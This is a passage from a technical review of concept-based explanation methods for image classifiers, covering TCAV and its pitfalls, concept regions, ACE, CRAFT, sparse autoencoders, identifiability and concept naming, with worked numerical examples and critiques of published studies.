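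A program then generates 30 pictures for each concept. For a colour, it makes images in various shades. For a leaf shape, it extracts the outline. For a symptom, it converts diseased leaves to greyscale, cuts out square patches that lie almost entirely inside the leaf, and joins four of them into one picture. Photographs of healthy leaves are the comparison set.

Amara and colleagues tested an Inception-V3 classifier that was right on 92% of its test pictures. For mosaic virus, yellow scored 0.97 and mosaic patches 0.9. For target spot, the typical spots had no importance, which the team suggests may explain why only 70% of the leaves assigned to that disease had it. But the typical symptom was also unimportant for Septoria leaf spot, and 90% of the leaves assigned to that disease had it.

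The ontology makes the choice of concepts less arbitrary, but the generated pictures introduce new problems. A plain yellow image differs from a photograph of a healthy leaf in colour, but it also lacks veins, edges and shadows. A linear classifier can use any of these differences, so the "yellow" vector may partly represent the absence of detail. The symptom pictures have a different problem, because the program cuts them from leaves with the disease being tested. A vector that points from healthy leaves to leaves with mosaic virus will probably raise the mosaic virus logit, whether or not the network responds to the patches.

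### Different examples give different vectors

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much a CAV depends on the pictures used to define it. For a ResNet18 scene classifier, they learned two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one from ADE20k and another from Pascal, which are both annotated photo collections. They then compared each pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

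The average cosine was only 0.078. In a layer with hundreds of units, two random directions also have a cosine close to 0, so the two vectors for "box" or "rock" had little in common. Yet the vectors detected their concepts well within their own collections, averaging over 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the low similarity comes from differences between the collections. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

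Low similarity gives no reason to assume that the TCAV scores would agree, though they still might, since moving along either of two perpendicular vectors can raise the logit. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend example pictures that resemble the classifier's training data, which makes the result more relevant to the pictures the classifier normally handles. Two experts could still collect different examples from the same source.

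Canizales and colleagues derived the directions from captions in 2026, which avoids the need to choose example pictures. But such a direction may also represent something other than the concept it is labeled with.

Another objection is that the network may not have learned the chosen concepts. One explanation of the class "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt that a network would recognise a bathroom by first recognising things that are harder to recognise, and they recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn. However, they measured difficulty by training linear classifiers on the features of a different network, a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, so their result doesn't show that the scene classifier lacked these concepts.

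Long lists of concepts are also hard for people to use. In a study with 125 participants, people recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in a picture when the explanation used eight concepts, but only 57% when it used 32. Most participants wanted no more than 32 concepts, and a complete ontology could easily exceed that.

### Vectors that contain more than their label

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied what a CAV can contain besides its intended concept. They generated pictures of simple shapes to control which colours, textures and shapes occurred together. One class, "striped triangle", did not depend on colour. When all combinations were equally common, only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores in several layers. In another version of the dataset, triangles were the only red shapes, and red also scored high. The vectors for "red" and "triangle"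 were more similar in this version, a problem known as entanglement.

Nicolson and colleagues consider the score for red misleading because the network recognised all 2,374 pictures with striped triangles in the test set. Triangles could have other colours too, so the network didn't need red to recognise them. But a network that treated red as additional evidence for a triangle could also have recognised them all, and the test set contained no red squares that could have revealed this. Testing the network on a red striped square would settle whether it uses red in the sense defined earlier.

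They also found that a CAV can depend on position. If all the example pictures have stripes on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". This can be useful when deliberate. For a class defined as striped triangles on the left, the vector for stripes on the left scored high, while the one for stripes on the right often scored no differently from vectors learned from random pictures. To detect this in a convolutional network, one can arrange the CAV's entries in the layer's original grid and calculate the length of the vector at each position. Large differences in length indicate that the CAV depends on position, and the greatest lengths show where the concept counts most.

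The choice of layer also affects the result. If a unit followed by ReLU has an activation of 2, adding 1 raises the output by 1, but if its activation is −3, adding 1 changes nothing. No single shift in the next layer can therefore reproduce the effect of adding 1 for every image. Nicolson and colleagues prove that two layers can have equivalent vectors only under conditions that a real network is unlikely to meet.

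In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the concept "striped" had a positive influence on the class "tiger" in a late layer but no detectable influence in earlier ones. For 14% of the concept-class pairs tested in this network, the direction of the influence in at least a quarter of the layers differed from that in the rest.

They recommend testing several layers, checking whether related concepts are as similar as expected, and looking for dependence on position. They tried this on a ResNet50 that detects melanoma, with 12 clinical concepts labelled by experts. The linear classifiers separated the clinical concepts with only 50–65% accuracy when the comparison pictures were random, and with 60–75% accuracy when they were pictures in which an expert had marked the concept as absent.

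The clinical scores looked convincing, but Nicolson and colleagues decided that none could be interpreted. Irregular signs raised the malignant score, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers. However, the vector for irregular blood vessels was more similar to the one for regular blood vessels than to most others, although the two have opposite meanings. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this is because both used the same pictures for comparison. If both vectors mostly represent "blood vessels are visible", a relative CAV trained on irregular against regular vessels would target the difference better.

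In this example, Nicolson's team had good reason to reject scores that agreed with medical knowledge. The scores in the retinopathy study therefore call for caution too, because such agreement was the main evidence that they were right.

### Separators that point the wrong way

Even with perfect example pictures, the normal of a linear separator may not be the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose stripes add 1 to the first of two units, while some unrelated feature, such as brightness, adds the same varying amount $n$ to both. With $t = 1$ for stripes and $t = 0$ for no stripes, the activations are

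$$a = (t + n,\; n)$$

Subtracting the second unit from the first removes the brightness and leaves exactly $t$, so the best separator has a normal along (1, −1). But adding stripes to a picture moves the activations along (1, 0). If the class logit depends only on the second unit and increases with it, stripes have no effect on the logit. The derivative along (1, −1) is still negative for every picture, so the TCAV score is 0 and stripes appear to count against the class.

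Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, identified this problem and proposed replacing the separator's normal with the difference between two averages:

$$v_C = \text{mean activation with the concept} - \text{mean activation without it}$$

In the example, the brightness averages out and the difference is (1, 0), as it should be. They call this a pattern-based CAV.

To test pattern-based vectors on real networks, Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to some skin pictures, brightened some hand X-rays, and generated artificial birds whose parts they could exchange. They found the true direction of change by comparing pairs of pictures with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16, the pattern-based vectors were closer to this direction than vectors from the usual separators. The separators were better at detecting whether a concept was present,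 and the researchers recommend them for that purpose.

They then tried to stop networks relying on the timestamp by training them further with a penalty on sensitivity to the vector. In VGG16, the share of relevance that LRP assigned to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern-based vector, but only to 55% with a common type of separator. Accuracy on pictures without timestamps fell from 82% to 80%. This is good evidence that the vector represented something VGG16 used. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, however, the pattern-based vector lowered the share by only two or three percentage points.

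The evidence for TCAV itself comes from the artificial birds. One part defined each class, so a network had to use that part. Pattern-based vectors got the maximum result in all three networks, but Pahde and colleagues measured only how far the score was from 0.5. A vector pointing in exactly the wrong direction would have scored 0 and also got the maximum result.

The difference of averages can also include features that merely occur together with the concept, which a separator may avoid. In the earlier example, 90% of the striped pictures had grass, compared with 10% of the others. If a layer has one unit for stripes and another for grass, the difference of averages is (1, 0.8), while a separator can use the stripes unit alone and find (1, 0). For the classifier whose score is $0.1 + 0.8G$, the derivative along (1, 0.8) is 0.64, which equals the misleading gap in average score between ordinary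 pictures with and without stripes. Pattern-based vectors therefore help when the other features vary independently of the concept, but they can make entanglement worse when those features occur together with it. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future research.

### When no straight line separates the concept

So far, every vector has assumed that a concept corresponds to one direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give an example in which this fails, with a classifier for zebras, tigers, lions and cows. Suppose their activations form four clusters at the corners of a square, with the striped animals at opposite corners:

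| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Cow | Zebra |
| Bottom | Tiger | Lion |

A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, so the classifier works. But no straight line can separate zebras and tigers from lions and cows. The difference of averages doesn't help either, because both pairs average to the centre of the square and the difference is zero.

Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept by a region, which can consist of several separate clusters. They measure the closeness of two points in the layer with a function $\kappa$, which is large for close points, and define the density of a concept at point $h$ as

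$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_n^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_n^{-})$$

where $h_n^{+}$ are the activations for the $N$ pictures with the concept and $h_n^{-}$ those for the $N$ pictures without it. The density is positive where examples with the concept are more concentrated. In practice, they find the boundary with a support vector classifier, which can draw curved boundaries using the same measure of closeness. The region on the positive side is the concept activation region (CAR).

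The regions detected concepts considerably more accurately than linear separators did, especially in later layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar also replaced the TCAV score with a TCAR score, the share of a class's pictures whose activations fall inside the region. They compared both scores with the share of each class's pictures that people had labeled as showing the concept. For handwritten digits, the correlation was 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV. For 200 bird species, it was 0.86 for TCAR and 0.52 for TCAV.

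This comparison favours TCAR because TCAR measures whether a concept is present. It uses no gradient and nothing after the chosen layer, so even a concept that the classifier doesn't use can get a TCAR score of 1. TCAV linked American crows to yellow wings, which they don't have, but the correlation can't show whether the vector was wrong or the network had an odd sensitivity.

In an appendix, Crabbé and van der Schaar describe a way to combine regions with a test of sensitivity. At each point, the gradient of $\rho$ gives the direction in which the concept's density increases fastest, and this direction can replace the CAV in the directional derivative. For the square of animals, it could point towards the zebras at one place and towards the tigers at another. The correlations above don't test this version. Canizales and colleagues still represented each concept by a single direction in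 2026.

### Concepts missing from the list

All these methods test only concepts somebody has thought of. In the tomato study, the classifier found 99% of the leaves damaged by spider mites, and 87% of the leaves it assigned to that class had this damage. Yet none of the concepts the ontology listed for this damage contributed significantly. Amara and colleagues infer that the network relied on some other bias in the dataset, but it might instead have used a genuine sign that the ontology omits, or a listed one that the generated pictures failed to capture.

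Here the low scores at least showed that something was missing, but high scores for the listed concepts give no such warning. Unlike LRP's pixel scores, which add up to the class score, TCAV scores don't add up to a total, so they can't show how much of the classifier's behaviour the list leaves unexplained. A skin classifier could have high scores for every sign in a dermatology textbook and still rely more heavily on a ruler beside the mole. Nicolson and colleagues did test for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, but they took these concepts from an earlier study of skin cancer diagnosis and had to label the pictures by hand.

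## How can concepts be found when nobody has listed them?

A widely distributed ResNet50 mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) linked the mistake to darkness. Most photographs of jack-o'-lanterns have a dark background, and the network had learned this correlation. An analyst listing concepts for this class in advance would probably have thought of pumpkins and carved faces, but perhaps not darkness.

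Discovery methods look for recurring patterns in the classifier's activations across many images. They return components, usually directions in a layer, and the images in which each component is strong. Someone still has to work out what each component represents. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes two main families of methods, clustering and matrix factorisation. Sparse autoencoders are a more recent alternative.

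### Clustering pieces of pictures

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced a clustering method called ACE. It looks for the concepts behind one class at a time:

1. Take 50 pictures of the class and cut each into 15, 50 and 80 segments of similar neighbouring pixels. Large segments can capture objects, and small ones can capture textures.
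2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, fill the space around it with grey, and record the activations in a late layer.
3. Group the segments into 25 clusters, keep the 40 segments closest to each cluster's centre, and discard clusters that are small or come from only a few pictures.
4. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the example pictures.

The clustering algorithm, k-means, chooses centres $c_1, \dots, c_{25}$ that minimise the total squared distance from each segment $s_i$ to its nearest centre:

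$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_{25}} \sum_i \min_j \| f_l(s_i) - c_j \|^2$$

ACE assumes that each segment belongs to one concept, but a piece of a zebra's flank is both striped and furry. It also assumes that the network responds to a segment on a grey background much as it would in the original picture. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE finds only concepts that appear as groups of pixels, so it misses more abstract ones.

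"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" applied ACE to an Inception-V3 network and 100 ImageNet classes. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball, and 48 of the 50 training pictures inspected contained a jersey. The clusters were also coherent. Thirty people, asked to pick the odd one out of six images, were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts.

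Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether these concepts were enough for the network to recognize a class by scattering segments from the class's four most important clusters over a blank picture. For 20 classes, including zebra, the network gave the right label more than 80% of the time. Pieces of zebra skin can therefore produce the label "zebra" without the animal's shape. But the result doesn't show whether the network used the stripes, the fur or both, because each segment contains both.

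### Adding components together

Matrix factorisation can represent one picture as a mixture of several concepts in different amounts. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) used it to replace ACE's clustering in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. Their method, ICE, makes it possible to add the components back together and measure how much information the decomposition lost. Of the several kinds of factorisation they compared, the non-negative kind was best at preserving the classifier's behaviour and at producing components that people found meaningful.

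Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, developed the approach further. They collect the pictures that the network assigns to a class, including the ones it gets wrong, and cut crops from them. They enlarge each crop to the full input size, so it needs no grey filling, and average each channel over all positions. The results form a matrix $A$ with one row per crop and one column per channel. CRAFT then factorises this matrix in the way that DCNE factorised maps:

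$$\min_{U \geq 0,\; W \geq 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \| A - U W^{\top} \|_F^2$$

where the norm adds up the squared errors of all entries. Each column of $W$ is a component, and each row of $U$ gives the amounts of the components in one crop. The method assumes that activations are never negative, which ReLU guarantees, and that concepts only add to one another. The analyst also has to choose the number of components.

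Suppose a layer has three units and the factorisation has found the components $w_1 = (1, 0, 1)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1, 1)$. A picture with activation (2, 1, 3) contains them with weights 2 and 1:

$$2\,(1, 0, 1) + 1\,(0, 1, 1) = (2, 1, 3)$$

If the class weights are (1, −0.5, 0.5), the logit is 2 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 3.0. The component $w_1$ contributes 2 × (1 + 0.5) = 3.0, and $w_2$ contributes 1 × (−0.5 + 0.5) = 0. A probe could therefore detect $w_2$ in the picture, but this class does not use it. A different class with weights (0, 1, 0) would get 1 from $w_2$ and nothing from $w_1$.

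In late layers, several concepts can merge into one component because they all support the same class. CRAFT therefore lets an analyst split a confusing component by taking the 10% of crops where it is most present and factorising their activations in an earlier layer. In a test, 37 people without training in the field picked the odd one out of five crops 61% of the time with the original components and 67% with the split ones. For 36 machine-learning experts, the scores were 70% and 75%, a difference that could be due to chance.

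CRAFT can produce explanations that a heat map can't. When a ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", the two most influential components seemed to stand for dirt and ski pants. People often wear ski pants when they shovel snow, and the network had apparently treated the spacesuit's trousers as ski pants.

Fel and colleagues also repeated the husky, leaf and fox tasks that Colin and colleagues had used to test heat maps. The table shows how accurately people predicted the classifier's output after the last round of training.

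| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| ACE | 72.7% | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| CRAFT | 95.5% | 85.5% | 49.4% |

CRAFT helped participants greatly with the huskies and wolves but not with the foxes. The fox result counts against the hope that concepts would provide what the heat maps lacked, although participants saw the concepts as example crops and maps, without names.

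### Inserting and deleting components

Fel and colleagues measure a component's importance by varying its amount and watching the output. They multiply each component's amount by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations, and pass them through the rest of the network to get an output $Y$. The total Sobol index of component $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \text{all } M_j \text{ with } j \neq i)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

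which is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if the amounts of all other components were fixed. In the example above, $Y = 3M_1$, so $w_1$ has an index of 1 and $w_2$ has an index of 0. Unlike deleting one component at a time, the index also captures effects that depend on combinations of components.

Two tests check the ranking. The deletion test removes components from the rebuilt activations, starting with the most important, and measures how fast the class score falls. The insertion test starts with no components, adds the most important first, and measures how fast the score rises. On more than 100,000 images, ranking the components by Sobol index made the score change faster in both tests than ranking them by TCAV score. This is unsurprising, since a TCAV score ignores the size of a component's effect.

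Steep curves can still hide several problems. Variance has no sign, so if one component adds 3 to the logit and another subtracts 3, both have an index of 0.5. The second is evidence against the class, but only the direction of the change in the deletion test would show this.

The tests also miss whatever the components fail to reconstruct. If the real activation is (2, 1, 3.4) and the components rebuild only (2, 1, 3), the missing 0.4 adds 0.2 to the logit, and no deletion or insertion of components will show this. A researcher should report how far the rebuilt activations change the output before deleting anything. The random multipliers vary each component independently, but concepts in photographs occur together, so the network may receive activations that no photograph would produce.

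Deleting a component may also leave the concept in place. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, guards against this when removing concepts from an image generator. He trains a probe on the raw activations, which can detect the concept through components outside the deleted set, and strengthens the removal until the probe detects the concept in at most 5% of the patches where it originally did. The same check would be useful for a classifier. If deleting a "snow" component leaves the label unchanged but a probe can still find snow, the experiment hasn't shown that the classifier ignores snow.

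### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT finds a small set of components for each class. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a single dictionary for all classes, usually with many more entries than the layer has units, and describes each activation with only a few of them. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, uses a standard form. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a code $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

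$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the code:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{mean squared error}(\hat{x}, x) + \lambda \cdot \text{mean}(|z|)$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary entries. The method assumes that each activation is a sum of only a few directions. A dictionary with more entries than there are units allows for concepts that share units, such as the snow, sand and bed linen in the earlier example.

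This objective does not reward entries for representing a single concept. Suppose all dictionary entries have length 1. Rebuilding (2, 1, 3) from entries along $w_1$ and $w_2$ requires code values of $2\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{2}$, a total of about 4.24. A single entry along (2, 1, 3) requires a code value of only $\sqrt{14}$, or about 3.74. If this mixture is common in the data, the penalty favours an entry for the mixture over separate entries for its parts.

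Sharma trained an SAE on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional classifier that recognised 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. For each picture, the network's last convolutional layer produces a 7 by 7 grid with 768 activations at each position. Sharma treated each position as a separate example and used an SAE with 8,192 dictionary entries. Its reconstructions preserved 99.8% of the variance in the activations.

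For each entry, Sharma collected the 50 image patches that activated it most. He then chose eight entries that looked interpretable, including ones for landing gear, cockpits and the struts between a biplane's wings. None responded to only one concept. The landing-gear entry for the Boeing 737 also responded to engines, and all of its top 50 patches came from Boeing 737s, so it might equally represent something else about that aircraft.

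He tested the eight entries in two ways. He blurred the part of the picture where each entry was most active, and he set each entry to zero in the code before decoding. The controls were a random region of the same picture and a random dictionary entry.

| Change | Fall in the correct class's logit | Same change, random control | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% |
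| Blur 3 by 3 patches | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% |
| Zero the entry at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Zero the entry at all positions | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% |

Blurring the regions had a large effect, but removing individual entries had almost none. Sharma suggests that the network's evidence is spread over many entries, so enough remains when one is removed. Blurring removes everything visible in the region, including whatever other entries represent. Removing an entry at one position was also bound to have a small effect, because the network averages the 49 positions before scoring the classes.

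Both controls have weaknesses. A random region may contain only sky, so the comparison partly shows that aircraft matter more than their surroundings. Setting a random entry of a sparse code to zero often changes nothing because the entry was already zero. A better control would blur another part of the aircraft or remove another active entry. Removing groups of related entries, which Sharma proposes for future work, would show whether landing gear matters when no single landing-gear entry does. Until then, the study gives little evidence that the classifier depends on the concepts in the eight descriptions.

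### A concept in pieces

An SAE may spread a concept over several entries because it is trained to encode each image patch separately. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that the usual objective sums a separate loss for each patch. Shuffling a photograph's patches together with their codes would leave the total loss unchanged. The objective therefore does not encourage the SAE to use the same entry for every patch of a lawn.

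Suppose two entries describe grass equally well, and a lawn covers four patches in a row. Using one entry for all four patches scores the same as alternating between the two. If the entries alternate, each one's map has gaps, and someone looking at either map would conclude that the network failed to detect half the lawn.

Neighbouring patches depend on each other in practice. In DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled photographs, a patch's neighbours predicted its activations better than the same number of random patches from the same picture did.

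Their method, Spatial-SAE, splits the code of each patch $i$ into a smooth part $s_i$ and a local part $r_i$. To the usual costs it adds a penalty on differences between the smooth parts of neighbouring patches,

$$\frac{\mu}{2} \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} w_{ij}\, \| s_i - s_j \|^2$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between the patches and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. A matching term encourages the local parts to differ between neighbours, so they can represent edges and small objects. With links of strength 1 and code values of 1, the lawn with a single entry has a sum of 0, while the alternating version has a sum of 2 for each of its three boundaries, or 6 in total.

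Mencattini and colleagues first tested this on artificial activations with known concepts, using four common rules for keeping codes sparse. For each rule, they made 300 comparisons between a Spatial-SAE and an ordinary SAE. The Spatial-SAE recovered the true concepts better in every comparison with two of the rules, in 98.7% with a third, and in 85.7% with the simple ReLU rule. However, its reconstructions were always worse with three of the four rules. The artificial concepts mostly covered adjacent patches, which favours the new method, although the team deliberately did not generate them from the exact model that Spatial-SAE assumes.

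They then trained SAEs on DINOv2's activations for ADE20K, a collection of photographs with labelled regions. For each labelled class, they found the entry that detected it best and expressed its score as a percentage of a linear probe's. When only the largest values of each code were kept, the average rose from 57.5 with an ordinary SAE to 65.4 with Spatial-SAE. A measure of how similar codes are within a region rose from 15.5 to 25.9. A language model that was not told where the entries came from also rated Spatial-SAE's higher.

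Part of this gain may come from filling in the maps. Spatial-SAE computes the smooth part of a patch's code from the surrounding patches alone, so it can mark grass at a patch whose own activations contain no sign of it. If people labelled the whole area as grass, this improves the score but makes the map a less accurate description of the network at that patch. DINOv2 also has no class labels to explain. Showing that the repaired entries describe a classifier's decisions better would require repeating Sharma's deletions with them.

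### Would another run find the same components?

Even perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right components. Suppose the dataset contains only pictures with activations (2, 1, 3), (1, 2, 3) and (3, 3, 6). The components $w_1 = (1, 0, 1)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1, 1)$ reconstruct them exactly, but so do $v_1 = (2, 1, 3)$ and $v_2 = (1, 2, 3)$, also without negative amounts. With the class weights from before, (3, 3, 6) has a logit of 4.5, which the two decompositions divide differently:

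| Decomposition | Contributions to the logit | Sobol indices |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ and $w_2$ | 4.5 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| $v_1$ and $v_2$ | 3.0 and 1.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 |

If $w_1$ stands for stripes and $w_2$ for grass, the first decomposition shows that the class score depends only on stripes. In the second, both components mix stripes with grass, and both contribute. Someone who called $v_2$ "grass" because it is mostly grass would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses grass. Insertion and deletion tests can't reveal the error, since each decomposition correctly predicts the effect of removing its own components.

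The ambiguity disappears if the data also include pictures of stripes alone and of grass alone, with activations along (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). An exact non-negative factorisation into two components must then return $w_1$ and $w_2$, up to scale. Real datasets may not contain such pictures for every concept, and real factorisations are approximate.

Non-negative factorisation generally has more than one solution, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge. The usual algorithm alternates between improving $U$ and improving $W$ until neither step helps, so the starting values can determine which solution it reaches. The result also depends on the number of components. With only one component for (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3), the best choice points along (1, 1, 2), which mixes stripes and grass equally. Allowing more components can instead split a single concept. ACE found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces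 as three separate concepts with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network distinguishes them or they should be merged.

The features an SAE finds also depend on more than the network. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) states in its subtitle that similar functional behaviour "does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

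An SAE's entries may also be no better than arbitrary ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with SAEs that had random weights, using four layers of a CLIP vision transformer. The comparison was visual, without a score, and used photographs that activated each entry to different degrees. Some trained entries in layers 3 and 9 seemed to stand for clearer concepts, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the difference from the random SAEs was not always sharp.

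The paper compared two SAEs on a language model, an ordinary one and one whose dictionary stayed frozen during training. The SAE with the frozen dictionary explained only 43% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary SAE. But when a probe could use only the best dictionary entry for a property, it scored 0.669 with the frozen dictionary and 0.721 with the trained one. Because the frozen dictionary did almost as well, a probe score near 0.7 is weak evidence that an SAE has discovered a concept. Studies of vision SAEs need the same comparison to show how much of a score comes from training.

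Leemann and colleagues examine when a discovery method is certain to find the right components. Suppose a list of numbers $z$ gives the true amount of each concept, a process $g$ turns these amounts into a picture, and the network turns the picture into activations $f(g(z))$. A method identifies the concepts if the directions it finds, stacked in a matrix $M$, always satisfy

$$M f(g(z)) = P S z$$

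where $P$ can only change the order of the concepts and $S$ can only change their scale. Even then, the method recovers no names.

Principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for perpendicular directions with uncorrelated amounts, meets this standard if the true concepts are uncorrelated, vary by different amounts, and have perpendicular directions in the layer. Independent component analysis (ICA) allows other angles, but the concepts must be statistically independent, and at most one may follow a normal distribution. The last condition is needed because two independent, normally distributed amounts of equal spread form a round cloud when plotted against each other. The cloud looks the same along any pair of perpendicular axes, so we can't tell from the data which axes are the original ones.

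Neither guarantee covers concepts that tend to occur together, such as darkness and jack-o'-lanterns. Leemann and colleagues therefore identify concepts by how they change an image. Their stricter condition requires small changes to different concepts to affect different pixels, as when one concept changes a bird's wings and another its legs. A weaker condition allows the affected pixels to overlap as long as the changes are independent in a precise geometric sense. They prove that a method can identify even correlated concepts if either condition holds. In their experiments, the new methods matched the true concepts up to 29% better than competing ones.

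The guarantees need strong assumptions. The layer must represent every concept along a straight direction and be unaffected by all other changes to the picture. There must also be exactly as many concepts as dimensions in the layer, so the results don't cover Sharma's SAE, which has 8,192 entries for 768 activations. Stripes and coat colour change the same pixels, so they violate the stricter condition. The theorems also concern the concepts that generated the pictures, and a classifier could represent all of these in its activations but use only one.

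### Looking for directions elsewhere

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, regard this last problem as a reason to stop looking for features in activations. They propose looking at how the network processes a picture instead. A ReLU network behaves like a linear function for small changes around any one picture, but different pictures can have different linear functions. Walker and colleagues summarise each function by a vector they call a centroid:

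$$\mu(x) = J(x)^{\top} \mathbf{1}$$

The matrix $J(x)$ gives the rate at which each output of a chosen part of the network changes with each input. Multiplying by a vector of ones adds these rates over all the outputs, which gives the centroid at $x$. On this view, a feature is a direction along which centroids vary, and an analyst can train probes or SAEs on centroids instead of activations.

In one experiment, the researchers coloured pictures of clothing and varied how strongly the colour correlated with the label. A linear probe could read the colour from the activations even when the colour was random. A linear probe on the centroids could read it only to the extent that colour helped predict the label. This is promising, but the experiment varied the correlation in the training data and did not directly measure whether the classifier used colour. Goyal and colleagues had found that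 a network can ignore a colour that is strongly correlated with the label. Recolouring the test pictures would show whether the centroid probe succeeds only when the classifier's answer depends on colour.

The researchers also trained SAEs on centroids and activations from DINOv2, using pictures from ten ImageNet classes. A linear classifier predicted the class of new pictures more accurately from the entries learned from centroids than from those learned from activations, and more of the centroid entries were active on those pictures. This shows that the centroid entries contain useful information about the classes, but not that they describe decisions, because DINOv2 makes no decisions about these classes.

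The definition of a centroid limits what it can reveal. If the chosen part of the network is linear, $J$ is the same for every picture, so all the centroids are identical. Adding up the outputs can also hide a feature. If stripes raise the zebra logit by 1 and lower the horse logit by 1, the effects cancel, and centroids computed from these logits would show no sensitivity to stripes, even though the classifier uses them to tell the two animals apart.

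## How do discovered components get names, and are the names right?

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used a collection of annotated photographs to find the SAE entry that best matched the label "sports ball" (*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*). The four photographs that activated this entry most strongly were all tennis scenes. Two clearly contained a ball, but at least one did not. To decide between the names "sports ball" and "tennis", we would need other pictures, such as a basketball on a driveway and an empty tennis court.

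A component isn't a domain-level feature until someone has settled on a name for it. Knowing that the classifier relied on "entry 1,207" doesn't help anyone predict how it will respond to a new picture, just as "channel 212" didn't help with the zebra.

A correct name has to pick out the same pictures as the component does. Suppose 100 pictures in a collection contain a sports ball, and the entry is active on 80 pictures, 60 of which contain one. The name's precision is 60/80 = 0.75, and its recall is 60/100 = 0.6. A common summary of the two is the F1 score:

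$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.6}{1.35} \approx 0.67$$

The counts should come from pictures that weren't used to choose the name, because some phrase will fit almost any ten pictures. The counts don't show whether the classifier uses the component.

### Choosing the names first

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, reverse the usual order and start from the names, with a method called Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD). For each class, it goes through these steps:

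1. A language model receives the class name and proposes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears", "green eyes" and "whiskers" for "cat". Filters remove generic words, the class name itself and near-duplicates.
2. CLIP estimates where each phrase applies. A program draws a small red circle at one position in the picture, and CLIP measures how well the marked picture fits the text "a photo of pointy ears". Repeating this over a grid, typically 7 by 7, gives a coarse map for each phrase.
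3. The maps form a matrix $S$ with one row per position and one column per phrase. Ordinary non-negative factorisation would learn both the amounts and the components from the classifier's activations $A$. LAD keeps the amounts fixed at $S$ and learns only the components $W$:

$$\min_{W \geq 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \| A - S W^{\top} \|_F^2$$

4. For a new picture, LAD keeps $W$ and calculates the amounts $\hat{S}$ that best rebuild the classifier's activations. CLIP plays no part in this step.

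The component called "pointy ears" is therefore the pattern of channels that best accompanies CLIP's map for "pointy ears". The classifier itself stays unchanged.

Akash and colleagues compared LAD with CRAFT, ICE and FACE. FACE is a factorisation method that also penalises changes in the classifier's predictions. The table gives the results for a ResNet34 and 500 ImageNet classes. Higher scores are better in both columns.

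| Method | Names its components | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | Yes | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | No | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | No | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | No | 0.907 | 0.545 |

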